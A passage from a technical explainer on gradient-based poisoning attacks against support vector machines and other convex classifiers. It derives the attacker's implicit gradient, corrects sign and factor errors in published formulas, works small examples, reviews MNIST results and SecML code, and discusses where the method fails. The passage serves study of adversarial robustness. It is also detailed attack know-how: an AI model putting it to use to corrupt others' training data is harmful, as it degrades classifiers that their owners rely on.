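The kink in the hinge loss causes little trouble here. A validation example with $g_k>0$ has zero loss, and a small move of the poison point leaves it at zero. An example with $g_k<0$ contributes $-g_k$, which is smooth. Biggio and colleagues therefore add up only the examples with a positive loss:

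$$\nabla_{x_c}L=-\sum_{k:\,g_k<0}\nabla_{x_c}g_k .$$

The poison point influences $g_k$ through its own kernel value with the validation example, through the dual weights of the other points, and through the bias. By the product rule,

$$\nabla_{x_c}g_k=\alpha_c\nabla_{x_c}Q_{kc}+\sum_{j}Q_{kj}\nabla_{x_c}\alpha_j+y_k'\nabla_{x_c}b .$$

The first term is the direct effect and follows from the kernel's formula. The other two are the indirect effect, which is the response of the trained model, and require the derivatives of the weights and the bias.

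### Holding the three sets fixed

The method for finding those derivatives came from work on training SVMs. *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*, by Cauwenberghs and Poggio, described an algorithm that learns one example at a time and keeps the solution exact for all examples received so far. A new example $c$ starts with weight $\alpha_c = 0$. If it lies beyond the margin, it is a reserve point and the solution does not change. Otherwise the algorithm gradually raises $\alpha_c$ and adjusts the bias and the weights of the margin points so that every earlier example still satisfies its KKT condition. Cauwenberghs and Poggio called these increments "adiabatic", a physics term for a change slow enough to keep a system in equilibrium.

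The adjustments are proportional to the increase in $\alpha_c$ as long as no point changes from one kind to another, so the algorithm can calculate how far $\alpha_c may rise before the first change. The new example may reach the margin or its weight may reach the cap $C$, a margin point's weight may fall to 0 or rise to $C$, or an error or reserve point may arrive at the margin. The algorithm raises $\alpha_c$ by that amount, updates the sets, and continues. It finishes after a finite number of steps with the same solution as an ordinary solver. It can also run in reverse to remove an example from a trained SVM without retraining.

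Biggio and colleagues used the same equilibrium argument, but they varied the position of a poison point already in the training set instead of its weight. Let $S$ be the set of margin points, and suppose that the poison point is an error point, with $\alpha_c=C$. If it moves by an infinitesimal amount and no training point is on the border between two sets, the margin, error and reserve sets keep the same members. Reserve points keep the weight 0 and error points keep the weight $C$, so only the margin points' weights and the bias can change, and they must change so that each margin point stays on the margin.

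### The bordered system and its inverse

Two conditions hold before and after the move: $g_i=0$ for every margin point, and $\sum_jy_j\alpha_j=0$. Differentiating both with respect to the poison point's $l$-th feature, $x_{cl}$, gives

$$Q_{SS}\frac{\partial\alpha_S}{\partial x_{cl}}+\alpha_c\frac{\partial Q_{Sc}}{\partial x_{cl}}+y_S\frac{\partial b}{\partial x_{cl}}=0,\qquad y_S^\top\frac{\partial\alpha_S}{\partial x_{cl}}=0 .$$

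The subscript $S$ selects the entries that belong to margin points, so $Q_{SS}$ contains the label-signed kernel values among them and $Q_{Sc}$ those between them and the poison point. In matrix form,

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&y_S^\top\\y_S&Q_{SS}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\partial b/\partial x_{cl}\\\partial\alpha_S/\partial x_{cl}\end{pmatrix}=-\alpha_c\begin{pmatrix}0\\\partial Q_{Sc}/\partial x_{cl}\end{pmatrix}.$$

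The matrix is $Q_{SS}$ bordered by the labels. The top entry on the right-hand side is zero because moving a point with a fixed weight doesn't change the balance of weights between the classes. Cauwenberghs and Poggio solve a system with the same matrix, but they increase the weight $\alpha_c$, which does change that balance, so their top entry is $y_c$ times the increase.

The matrix does not depend on $l$, so one inverse serves all 784 pixels. Let $v$ be the solution of $Q_{SS}v=y_S$, and let $\zeta=y_S^\top v$. The inverse is then

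$$\begin{pmatrix}0&y_S^\top\\y_S&Q_{SS}\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\frac1\zeta\begin{pmatrix}-1&v^\top\\v&\zeta Q_{SS}^{-1}-vv^\top\end{pmatrix}.$$

The 2012 paper omits the $\zeta$ in front of $Q_{SS}^{-1}$ and carries the omission through to the final gradient. The 2014 chapter restores it. The omission matters because the changes in the weights must cancel between the two classes, and without the factor they do so only if $\zeta$ happens to be 1. Suppose the margin points are $(1,0)$ with label $+1$ and $(0,1)$ with label $-1$, and the kernel is linear. Then $Q_{SS}$ is the identity matrix, $v=(1,-1)$ and $\zeta=2$. The lower right block of the inverse, which turns disturbances of the margin conditions into changes of weight, is

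$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\ \text{(correct)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac12\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\ \text{(as printed in 2012)}.$$

The correct block always changes both weights by the same amount, so the classes stay in balance. If the other block is used, a disturbance at the first point changes only the second point's weight.

The block formula also requires $Q_{SS}$ to be invertible, but the bordered system can have a unique solution even when it isn't. In the earlier example of five points on a line, the margin points at $1$ and $-1$ give a $Q_{SS}$ whose four entries are all 1. This matrix has no inverse, but the bordered matrix has determinant $-4$, so the system has a unique solution. An implementation can avoid the problem by working with the whole bordered matrix, as Biggio, Demontis and Melis do in SecML, a Python library for testing machine learning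 models against attacks. Their matrix has kernel values without label factors in the middle and ones along the border, because they store each dual weight multiplied by its label.

### The final gradient and its sign

Multiplying out the system gives the response of the trained model:

$$\frac{\partial\alpha_S}{\partial x_c}=-\frac{\alpha_c}{\zeta}\big(\zeta Q_{SS}^{-1}-vv^\top\big)\frac{\partial Q_{Sc}}{\partial x_c},\qquad\frac{\partial b}{\partial x_c}=-\frac{\alpha_c}{\zeta}\,v^\top\frac{\partial Q_{Sc}}{\partial x_c}.$$

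Substituting these into the derivative of $g_k$, and that into the derivative of $L$, gives the gradient that the attacker follows:

$$\nabla_{x_c}L=-\alpha_c\sum_{k:\,g_k<0}\Big(M_k\frac{\partial Q_{Sc}}{\partial x_c}+\frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial x_c}\Big),\qquad M_k=-\frac1\zeta\Big(Q_{kS}\big(\zeta Q_{SS}^{-1}-vv^\top\big)+y_k'v^\top\Big).$$

The row vector $M_k$ translates a disturbance at the margin points into a change in the margin of validation example $k$.

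Equation (10) of the 2012 paper has no minus sign in front of the sum. Without it, the expression is the gradient of $\sum g_k$, and a step along it widens the margins of the validation examples, which lowers their loss. The matching equation (8) in the 2014 chapter has the same omission. This is almost certainly a slip in writing up, since the reported errors rise during the attack. (Both equations also sum over all $m$ validation examples, although the text before them restricts the sum to those with a positive loss.)

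The SecML code has the right sign. Biggio and Demontis start from the derivative of the hinge loss with respect to the classifier's score, which is $-y_k'$ for an example with positive loss and 0 otherwise. This derivative supplies both the minus sign and the restriction to examples with positive loss. A disabled line in the same file would reverse the sign of only the indirect term, and may be left over from debugging.

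The factor $\alpha_c$ multiplies the whole gradient. If the poison point becomes a reserve point, $\alpha_c=0$, so the gradient vanishes and the attack stalls. Biggio and Demontis return a zero vector in this case without solving anything. If the SVM has no margin points, they return only the direct term, because no weight can change in response to the poison point.

### A calculation with two training points

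A small SVM shows how the direct and indirect effects combine. It has two features, a linear kernel, no bias and $C=2$. Without a bias, the system has no border, so the response of the weights is $-\alpha_cQ_{SS}^{-1}\,\partial Q_{Sc}/\partial x_c$. The clean training set contains only the point $(1,0)$ with label $+1$, and the attacker adds $(p,q)$ with label $-1$. The validation set contains only the point $(1,1)$ with label $+1$.

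Start with the poison point at $p=0$, $q=0.25$. It is an error point, so its weight is 2, while the clean point lies on the margin. If $\alpha_1$ is the clean point's weight, then

$$w=\alpha_1(1,0)-2(p,q)=(\alpha_1-2p,\,-2q).$$

The clean point stays on the margin only if $w^\top(1,0)=1$, which requires $\alpha_1=1+2p$. The parameters are therefore $w=(1,-2q)$, which does not depend on $p$. Moving the poison point to the right would lower the first parameter, but the clean point's weight $\alpha_1$ rises by just enough to cancel the change. The validation score is $1-2q$ and the hinge loss is $2q$, which is 0.5 at the start.

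The general formula gives the same result. The kernel values are $Q_{11}=1$, $Q_{1c}=-p$, $Q_{k1}=1$ and $Q_{kc}=-(p+q)$, so $\partial\alpha_1/\partial(p,q)=-2\,(-1,0)=(2,0)$. The contributions to the gradient of the loss are:

| Contribution | with respect to $p$ | with respect to $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, $-\alpha_c\,\partial Q_{kc}$ | $2$ | $2$ |
| Indirect effect, $-Q_{k1}\,\partial\alpha_1$ | $-2$ | $0$ |
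| Total | $0$ | $2$ |

An attacker who treated the dual weights as fixed would keep only the first row and move the point diagonally. With a step of length 0.1, the full gradient moves the point to $(0,0.35)$, where the loss is 0.70. With the weights fixed, the same step length moves it to about $(0.07,0.32)$, where the loss is 0.64, because part of the step changes $p$. Following the gradient with the sign as printed moves the point to $(0,0.15)$ and lowers the loss to 0.30.

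As the poison point continues upward with $p=0$, its margin, $y_cf(x_c)=2q^2$, grows until it reaches 1 at $q=1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$. There the poison point changes from an error point into a margin point, and its weight begins to fall. Both points are now on the margin, so $w=(1,-1/q)$ and the loss is $1/q$.

| $q$ (with $p=0$) | Poison weight $\alpha_c$ | $w$ | Score of $(1,1)$ | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
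| $0.25$ | $2$ | $(1,-0.5)$ | $0.5$ | $0.5$ |
| $0.5$ | $2$ | $(1,-1)$ | $0$ | $1$ |
| $0.707$ | $2$ | $(1,-1.414)$ | $-0.414$ | $1.414$ |
| $1$ | $1$ | $(1,-1)$ | $0$ | $1$ |
| $2$ | $0.25$ | $(1,-0.5)$ | $0.5$ | $0.5$ |

At $q=2$ the poison point does no more damage than at the start. As in the least-squares example, a point far out on its own side needs only a small parameter to reach its target score. The SVM misclassifies the validation point only when $q$ is between 0.5 and 1, and it classifies the clean training point correctly throughout.

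The peak at 0.707 is a maximum only along this vertical line. For other values of $p$ close to zero, the poison point changes kind at $q=\sqrt{(1+p)/2}$, where the loss is $\sqrt{2(1+p)}$, so the attacker can increase the loss by moving the point up and to the right along this ridge. The derivative with respect to $p$ is therefore zero only while the poison point is an error point.

Apart from the ridge, the derivation also needs a correction. It assumes that $x_c$ enters each margin point's condition only through that point's kernel value with the poison point, multiplied by $\alpha_c$. This is wrong for the poison point's own condition, where $x_c$ appears in the kernel value with every support vector. For example, retraining gives a loss of $(1+p)/q$, whose derivative with respect to $p$ is 1 at $p=0$, $q=1$. The formula gives 0 there, even with the right sign and factor. The SecML code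 applies the formula to any poison point with a non-zero weight, but a comment beside that test contains a stricter version that would have excluded every point with a weight below $C$.

### Linear, polynomial and RBF kernels

The poison point's features enter the gradient only through the derivatives of kernel values, so switching to another kernel means replacing one formula. The 2014 chapter lists three such formulas, given here with $r$ for the polynomial's degree. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel measures similarity by distance.

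| Kernel | $K(x_i,x_c)$ | Gradient with respect to $x_c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $x_i^\top x_c$ | $x_i$ |
| Polynomial | $(x_i^\top x_c+R)^r$ | $r\,(x_i^\top x_c+R)^{r-1}x_i$ |
| RBF | $e^{-\gamma\lVert x_i-x_c\rVert^2}$ | $2\gamma K(x_i,x_c)\,(x_i-x_c)$ |

In 2012 Biggio and colleagues differentiated with respect to the step direction rather than to the poison point. This multiplies each formula by the step length $t$, which makes no difference once the attacker rescales the gradient to length one. They also defined the RBF kernel with $\gamma/2$ in the exponent, so the same $\gamma$ gives a wider kernel in their paper.

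With the linear kernel, the gradient for a poison point that is an error point doesn't depend on the point's position, so the point moves in a straight line until some training point changes kind or some validation example starts or stops incurring hinge loss. The formula has no term that slows the point down, and the validation loss has no upper limit as the features grow, so an attack on a linear SVM needs a bound on the features.

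An RBF kernel itself leaves the attacker little to gain by moving the poison point outside the region where the data lie. For any other point, the kernel's gradient with respect to the poison point is zero when the two coincide, largest in magnitude at a distance of $1/\sqrt{2\gamma}$, and quickly shrinks beyond that. A poison point far from all the data therefore has a gradient close to zero.

The attack takes derivatives with respect to the raw features, such as pixel brightness, even when the kernel corresponds to a classifier in a space with many more dimensions. Biggio and colleagues considered this a main advance on earlier attacks on kernel methods, which built the attack point in the kernel's feature space. An attacker has no practical way to submit such a point, and it may not correspond to any real input.

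### The attack algorithm

Biggio and colleagues call the class the poison point is labeled as the "attacking" class and the other the "attacked" class. The attack starts by copying an example from the attacked class and flipping its label. It then follows the same loop of training, gradient step and projection into the box as for a smooth learner. The attacker rescales the gradient to length one before each step, so the poison point always moves the same distance $t$.

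The flipped label matters because the poison point has to begin as a support vector. A copy of an attacked-class example with the other label usually lies on the wrong side of the boundary, so it starts as an error point with weight $C$. Any starting point deep enough inside the attacking class's margin would also work. A point that starts near the margin's edge may become a reserve point after a few steps, which stops the attack.

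The steps are small because the gradient is valid only while the three sets keep their members. Cauwenberghs and Poggio can calculate the largest increase in a weight that leaves the sets unchanged, but Biggio and colleagues found it difficult in general to do the same for a move of the poison point. They also rejected line search, which tries several step lengths and keeps a good one, because updating the SVM after a large step may take too much computation. They chose many tiny steps and left the calculation of the largest safe step to future work. That calculation looks feasible for a linear kernel, because as long as the poison point is an error point, the weights, the bias and the margins of all the other training points are linear functions of its position. Only the poison point's own margin is quadratic, like the $2q^2$ in the example.

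After each step, the incremental SVM adds the moved point to the solution for the clean data, which avoids training from scratch. The 2014 chapter allows full retraining if the data set is small enough. Demontis and Biggio do this in SecML (*Source code for secml.adv.attacks.poisoning.c_attack_poisoning*), refitting the classifier whenever the poison point has moved. They also add random noise of up to 0.001 per feature to the starting point.

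The attack optimizes multiple poison points one at a time. Biggio and colleagues acknowledged that moving the points jointly might work better, and that choosing which examples to copy was a separate problem they had not solved. SecML moves the last point in the list first and lets the user request further passes over the whole set.

### Results on artificial data

The first experiment in the 2012 paper uses data with two features, so that Biggio and colleagues could compare the attack's path with the error surface over the whole square $[-5,5]^2$. Each class follows a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 0.6 in each direction, centred at $(-1.5,0)$ for the negative class and $(1.5,0)$ for the positive one. They drew 25 training and 500 validation points per class, set $C=1$, and attacked with one negative poison point, which is 2% of the clean training set.

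With a linear kernel, the poison point moved to a corner of its box, which ran from $-4$ to $4$ in both directions. This is expected for a loss with no upper limit, and it means the choice of box determined how much damage the attack did. With an RBF kernel, the point stopped at a local maximum of the hinge loss inside the box, which also happened to give the highest classification error there. The surfaces for hinge loss and classification error had similar shapes, which supports using hinge loss as a proxy for classification error.

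The absolute damage was modest, with the colour scale for classification error reaching about 6% for the linear kernel and 3.5% for the RBF kernel over all positions in the square. The experiment is better evidence that gradient ascent finds good positions than that one point can ruin a classifier. It is also an easy test of gradient ascent, because a surface over two features has few places where the search can get stuck.

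SecML's tutorial *Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning models* suggests a similar effect with an RBF kernel. It draws 100 points each for training, validation and testing from two Gaussian clusters, then adds 20 poison points, equal to 20% of the clean training set. Test accuracy falls from 94% to 88%, or six more errors on the 100 test points. The tutorial doesn't include a run with 20 random label flips, so it doesn't show how much of the drop is due to the gradient.

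### Results on handwritten digits

The better-known results come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs to separate 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. They scaled each pixel to lie between 0 and 1, set $C=1$, and drew 100 training and 500 validation images at random for each pair. They tested on all the MNIST test images of the two digits, roughly 2,000 per pair.

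In the paper's "exemplary runs", a single poison point raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The lower figures already include one mislabelled image, since the attack starts from a label flip. The increase therefore comes from the several hundred gradient steps in each run, which is good evidence that optimizing the features does much more harm than a random label flip. It doesn't establish how often an attack does so well. According to the 2014 chapter, each of these runs was the best of five, with a new starting point each time, so 15–20% is the result of a lucky start rather than a typical one. Restarts are still fair in a worst-case analysis, because an attacker who has the training data can run the attack privately and submit only the best point.

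In all three pairs, the poison image came to look more like the class it was labeled as. The lower stroke of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1, the bottom of the 9 became rounder, like that of an 8, and a ring of noise resembling a 0 appeared around the 4. The direct term of the gradient may explain this. It pulls the poison point toward validation images of the attacked class that have a positive hinge loss. For an attack on the 7s, these are the 7s that the classifier does not clearly separate from the 1s.

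One point in 101 can do this much partly because the box is so large. Each of the 784 pixels can range from 0 to 1, so an error point's contribution to the parameters, $Cy_cx_c$, can have a length of up to $C\sqrt{784}=28$. The small training set also helps the attacker, since only 100 clean images are available to offset this contribution. In 2014, Biggio and colleagues proposed studying bounded losses such as the ramp loss, which stops growing once an example is wrong by a certain amount. Such a loss limits the effect of any single point but makes training non-convex.

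A second experiment added more poison points, up to about 8% of the training data, and averaged the results over repeated random draws of the training and validation sets. The error rose steadily with the number of points for all three pairs. The starting points were random, without restarts, and the attacker needed 4–6% of the training data, or about four to six points for 100 clean images, to reach the 15–20% error that the best single points had caused. These averages are a better guide to what the attack usually does, although they too assume full knowledge of the training data.

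The average errors are uncertain because the error varied a great deal from run to run, which Biggio and colleagues attributed to the small training and validation sets. The error was also generally higher on the validation set than on the test set. They explained this by the validation set's smaller size, but selection probably contributes too. The attacker chooses the poison point for the damage it does to the 500 validation images, so the test error is the better one to quote.

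Digits are also a convenient case because the features are the image's pixel values. An attacker who has computed 784 pixel values can save them as a picture and submit it. A spam filter uses features extracted from a message, such as word counts, and following the gradient may lead to a feature vector that no message has. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues left open this inverse problem of constructing a real object from its features. In the 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues suggested for evasion attacks that the attacker alter the real object at every step, keeping its features as close as possible to the point computed from the gradient.

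## When the gradient exists and when it misleads

The implicit gradient depends on five assumptions. When one of them fails, the attacker sometimes gets a singular matrix, which reveals the problem. In other cases, the formula returns a wrong value with no such warning.

| Assumption | What can happen without it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The learner has one solution and the linear system is invertible | The validation loss has no single value, or the system has no unique solution | Penalize all the parameters |
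| No training point of an SVM changes kind | The gradient jumps | Small steps, or gradients from several nearby points |
| Training runs to the optimum | The gradient is biased | Train longer |
| Features are continuous and labels fixed | There is no derivative to follow | Rounding, or a combinatorial search |
| A local maximum is good enough | The attack stops well short of the worst case | Several starting points |

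### A unique solution and an invertible system

The squared penalty $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ keeps the Hessian invertible for any smooth convex loss. If $\varphi_i''$ is the second derivative of the loss on example $i$ with respect to its score, then for every vector $v$

$$v^\top Hv=\sum_i\varphi_i''\,(v^\top x_i)^2+\lambda\|v\|^2\ \ge\ \lambda\|v\|^2 .$$

No eigenvalue of $H$ is below $\lambda$, so a small disturbance of size $\epsilon$ in the stationarity equations moves the parameters by at most about $\epsilon/\lambda$. Costa and colleagues prove the same bound for logistic regression, with $2\lambda$ in place of $\lambda$ because they write the penalty without the factor $\frac12$. They also give every example a constant feature equal to 1, so the bias becomes an ordinary parameter and the penalty covers it.

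The standard SVM leaves the bias unpenalized, and this can cause trouble. Take one feature and $C=1$. The clean examples lie at $2$ and $1$ with label $+1$ and at $-2$ with label $-1$, and the attacker adds a copy of the example at $1$ with its label flipped. The SVM returns $w=\frac12$ and $b=0$. The examples at $2$ and $-2$ are margin points with weight $\frac18$ each, and the other two are error points. The matrices are

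$$Q_{SS}=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&y_S^\top\\y_S&Q_{SS}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&-1\\1&4&4\\-1&4&4\end{pmatrix},$$

with determinants $0$ and $-16$. The inverse that Biggio and colleagues printed fails here, as it does for the five points on a line, but the bordered system has a unique solution. In that solution, each margin weight rises by $\frac14$ per unit that the poison point moves to the right, while $w$ and $b$ stay the same. The two margin conditions are two linear equations in the two unknowns $w$ and $b$, so the model cannot change as long as both examples remain on the margin. The poison point has the largest weight the SVM allows, and yet the gradient is zero everywhere between $x_c=0.5$ and $x_c=4.5$.

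More generally, $d+1$ margin points in general position determine a linear SVM with $d$ features. This can easily happen with a handful of features, but not with 784 pixels and 100 training images, because it would take 785 margin points.

At $x_c=4.5$ both margin weights reach the cap. Above that value all four examples are error points, so the bordered matrix shrinks to the single entry 0. At $x_c=4.7$ the SVM has $w=0.3$, but every bias from $-0.4$ to $0.4$ gives the same training objective. The hinge loss on a validation example at $1$ with label $+1$ could be anything from 0.3 to 1.1, depending on the bias, so the attacker's objective is no longer a function of the poison point.

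*Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2024) describes two conventions for such ties in bilevel optimization. The optimistic convention gives the outer player the best of the tied solutions, here a loss of 1.1, and the pessimistic one gives the worst, 0.3. A real attacker gets whichever solution the victim's solver returns.

Solla and Royset, in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, avoid ties by adding a small squared penalty on all the inner problem's variables and replacing the part of its objective that has kinks with a smooth approximation. As both changes shrink, the points their algorithm finds approach stationary points of the original problem, provided the original problem is well behaved near the limit. In the SVM above, a small penalty on the bias would select $b=0$, giving a loss of 0.7. However,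 this is the loss of a slightly different learner, which the victim may not use.

### When a training point changes kind

In the earlier example with two training points and the poison point at $(p,q)$, the slope of the validation loss along the line $p=0$ jumps from $2$ to $-2$ at $q=0.707$, where the poison point becomes a margin point.

To correct the published formula for a poison point that is itself a margin point, let $S$ include $c$, and write $\partial_l$ for the derivative with respect to the $l$-th feature of the poison point. The conditions for the other margin points are the same as before. For the poison point's own condition, $g_c=0$, the product rule gives

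$$\sum_{j\in S}Q_{cj}\,\partial_l\alpha_j+y_c\,\partial_lb+\sum_{j\ne c}\alpha_j\,\partial_lQ_{cj}+\alpha_c\,\partial_lK(x_c,x_c)=0 .$$

In $K(x_c,x_c)$ both arguments move. By symmetry, the derivative is twice what it would be if only one of them moved. One half joins the sum over $j\ne c$ to make $y_c\,\partial_lf(x_c)$, the change in the poison point's own margin when the model stays fixed. The other half is the term that the published formula already has. The complete system is therefore

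$$\begin{pmatrix}0&y_S^\top\\y_S&Q_{SS}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\partial_lb\\\partial_l\alpha_S\end{pmatrix}=-\alpha_c\begin{pmatrix}0\\\partial_lQ_{Sc}\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}0\\y_c\,\partial_lf(x_c)\,e_c\end{pmatrix},$$

where $e_c$ has a 1 in the poison point's row and zeros elsewhere. With a linear kernel, $\partial_lf(x_c)$ is just $w_l$.

We can test this on the example with two training points. At $(p,q)=(0,1)$ both points are on the margin with weight 1, $w=(1,-1)$, and $Q_{SS}$ is the identity matrix. The disturbance is $(-1,0)$ in the clean point's row and $x_c+y_cw=(-1,2)$ in the poison point's row. The gradient with respect to $(p,q)$ is therefore $(1,0)$ for the clean point's weight and $(1,-2)$ for the poison point's weight. The resulting gradient of the validation loss is $(1,-1)$, which matches the gradient of the exact loss, $(1+p)/q$. Without the extra term the computed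 gradient is $(0,0)$, so an attack would stop there although the loss can still rise.

Even with correct gradients, fixed steps work badly at a ridge like this. Suppose the attacker starts at $(0,0.65)$ and takes steps of length 0.1. The poison point crosses the ridge at every step:

| Step | Position | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(0,\,0.65)$ | $1.300$ |
| 1 | $(0,\,0.75)$ | $1.333$ |
| 2 | $(0.06,\,0.67)$ | $1.340$ |
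| 3 | $(0.06,\,0.77)$ | $1.377$ |
| 4 | $(0.12,\,0.69)$ | $1.378$ |

Most of the movement is up and down. An attacker who stops when a step gains less than 0.01 would give up at step 2.

Gradient sampling, which Solla and Royset use, handles this better. The attacker computes gradients at several random points near the current one and moves along the shortest vector that is a weighted average of them. On the ridge at $(0,0.707)$, the gradients on the two sides are $(0,2)$ and $(1.41,-2)$. Their shortest weighted average is $(0.63,0.22)$, which points along the ridge. A random point almost never lands on a kink, so the method doesn't need Fiacco's condition that every active constraint has a positive multiplier. However, the attacker must train the classifier once for each sampled point.

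Sampling doesn't help when a poison point lies well inside the reserve region, because the nearby gradients are also zero. The attacker has to restart from somewhere else.

### Training that stops early

The derivation differentiates $G(\hat w(x_c),x_c)=0$, which holds only at the exact optimum. A solver that stops early returns some other parameters $\tilde w$, with a leftover training gradient $r=G(\tilde w,x_c)$. Differentiating that equation instead gives

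$$\frac{d\tilde w}{dx_c}=-H^{-1}\Big(\frac{\partial G}{\partial x_c}-\frac{dr}{dx_c}\Big).$$

The implicit gradient omits the last term. This matters if the victim also stops training early, because the term is then part of how their model responds to the poison. If the victim trains to the optimum, the usual derivative is correct, but the attacker has evaluated it at the wrong parameters.

The one-parameter least-squares classifier illustrates both cases. Let $x_c=1$, and let the attacker train with three steps of gradient descent from $w=0$ with step size 0.1. This gives $\tilde w=0.196$ instead of 0.25, and $r=-0.216$. The implicit gradient of the validation loss at $\tilde w$ is 0.280. For a fully trained victim the true value is 0.281, so the attacker's estimate is nearly exact, mainly because two errors happen to cancel. For a victim who also stops after three steps, $dr/dx_c=0.432$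 and the true gradient is 0.193, so the attacker's estimate is 45% too high.

The error can also change the gradient's sign. At $x_c=-0.8$, the same three steps give $+0.010$, while the correct gradient for a fully trained victim is $-0.015$.

The attacker can at least measure $r$, since it is just the training gradient at the parameters the solver returned. Strong convexity then limits the error in the parameters:

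$$\|\tilde w-\hat w\|\le\frac{\|r\|}{\lambda}.$$

This bound is loose when the penalty is weak. If $\lambda=0.001$, a leftover gradient of length 0.01 allows an error of length 10. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) notes that attacks based on the implicit function theorem must train the learner to stationarity for every attack gradient they compute. If the victim stops training early, the attacker can instead differentiate through the training steps.

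An SVM solver that stops early causes a further problem, because the attacker has to use the training points' weights to decide which equations go into the system. With $C=1$, a weight of 0.9999 could belong to a margin point or to an error point whose weight hasn't yet reached 1.

### Continuous features and fixed labels

A gradient step assumes that the poison point can move a little in any direction. If the permitted region is a box, projection just sets each feature that has left its range to the nearest permitted value. But Biggio and colleagues rescale the gradient before they project, so the projection can remove most of the step. If the first feature is already at its upper limit and the rescaled gradient is $(0.995,0.1)$, a step of length 0.1 moves the point by only 0.01, and the attack may stop because so little has changed. Before rescaling, the attacker can avoid this by setting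 to zero the gradient components that would push features out of range.

Discrete features are harder. A word is either in a message or not, so its feature is 0 or 1. The attacker can let the feature vary between these values, run the ascent, and round at the end, but rounding can undo much of the gain. Suppose that both features in the example with two training points must be 0 or 1. The validation loss is then 0 for a poison point at $(0,0)$, 1 at $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, and 2 at $(1,1)$. An ascent that stops at $(0,0.75)$ with a loss of 1.33 rounds to $(0,1)$, where the loss is only half that of the best point. Trying all four combinations is easy, but 100 such features have about $10^{30}$ combinations. An exact search with integer variables is possible in principle, but Costa and colleagues say that one such attack, on ridge regression with categorical features, reached a proven optimum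 only on toy examples.

Labels are discrete too, which is why the attacker fixes $y_c$ at the start. There are about 75 million ways to choose which 5 of 100 existing labels to flip. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies how few labels an attacker must flip before some linear classifier fits all the labels and misclassifies a chosen test point. It shows that this problem is NP-complete, so no fast algorithm solves every case unless P = NP.

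Their proof turns a graph into a training set, with a negative example for each vertex and a positive example for each edge. To change the class of the test point, the attacker has to flip the label of at least one endpoint, or of the edge itself, for every edge. Flipping an edge's label never reduces the total number of flips needed, so finding the smallest attack amounts to finding a smallest vertex cover, a classic NP-hard problem. A triangle gives six examples, and the attacker has to flip two of them.

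Worst-case hardness doesn't make actual data sets safe. With thousands of handwritten training digits, Gupta and colleagues found a 0 that could be classified as a 4 after only two training labels were flipped. But they counted the flips needed for a suitable classifier to exist. A particular learner, which may leave some training examples misclassified, could need more or fewer flips.

### Local maxima and starting points

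The least-squares example also illustrates how much restarts can help. With $x_c$ limited to the range from $-3$ to $3$, a start to the right of $-0.65$ ends at $3$ with a loss of 0.587, and a start to the left ends at $-3$ with a loss of 0.170. A random start reaches the higher loss 61% of the time, and at least one of five random starts almost always does.

Restarts are less reliable when good starting points are rare. If one start in twenty leads to the best maximum, five starts find it only 23% of the time. Nobody knows the proportion of good starts for the 784-pixel problems, but the gap Biggio and colleagues saw between the best of five starts and a single start suggests it is well below one.

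A failed attack may therefore mean that the learner is robust, or just that the ascent got stuck.

### Differentiating the conditions or replacing the learner

An attacker can use the KKT conditions in two ways, which papers on poisoning don't always distinguish. In the first, the method described so far, the attacker retrains after every step, so every intermediate model is one the learner would produce. In the second, the attacker replaces retraining with one large problem for a solver, in which the poison points, the parameters and the multipliers are all unknowns and the KKT conditions are constraints. Mei and Zhu write down this second problem and call it equivalent to the first, but their algorithm retrains after each step, so it uses the first method.

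The two problems are equivalent for global solutions under mild conditions. Dempe and Dutta (2012), in *Is bilevel programming a special case of a mathematical program with complementarity constraints?*, prove this for a convex inner problem that satisfies Slater's condition, meaning that some point satisfies every inequality constraint strictly. The SVM always meets this condition, because large enough slacks satisfy all its constraints strictly.

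An example in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) illustrates why the condition is necessary. The inner player chooses $y$ to minimize $x^2y$ subject to $y^2\le0$, so $y$ must be 0. The outer player chooses $x$ to minimize $(x-1)^2+y^2$, so the correct choice is $x=1$. But the stationarity condition that replaces the inner problem is $x^2+2\mu y=0$, and with $y=0$ it holds only at $x=0$, so the replaced problem's only solution is $x=0$ instead of $x=1$.

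Most solvers find local solutions, though, and for these the replacement can fail even when the inner problem is convex, has a unique solution and satisfies Slater's condition. In an example from Dempe and Dutta, the inner problem is to find the point closest to $(0,-1)$ in the overlap of two discs, and the outer problem is to position the discs. At one position the discs coincide, so the two constraints are identical and their multipliers can be any nonnegative pair that adds up to 1. Moving both discs equally from this position can improve the outer objective, but the multipliers are always equal along that path. A solver that reaches this position with multipliers of, say, 0.9 and 0.1 finds no improvement nearby, because every better solution has multipliers close to 0.5 and 0.5. It therefore reports a local optimum that the original problem doesn't have.

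Under the same conditions, a local solution of the original problem is always a local solution of the replaced one, whatever the multipliers, but the converse can fail. To show that a local solution of the replaced problem is also one of the original, one has to check local optimality for every possible vector of multipliers, or only for the corners of the set of these vectors if the constraint gradients meet an additional condition. Dempe and Dutta also note that the replaced problem violates the Mangasarian-Fromovitz condition, a standard regularity condition, at every feasible point. General-purpose solvers often depend on such conditions for their guarantees.

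Ridge regression and logistic regression with a squared penalty don't have this problem. They have no multipliers, and the trained parameters vary continuously with the poison point, so local solutions correspond exactly. The SVM is more exposed because two copies of a margin point in the training set can share its dual weight in any proportion, as the two discs do. This could happen when several poison points start from the same example or end up at the same place. An attacker who differentiates the conditions would notice, since two identical rows make the bordered matrix singular, but a solver working on the replaced problem might not detect it.

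### What the hardness results imply

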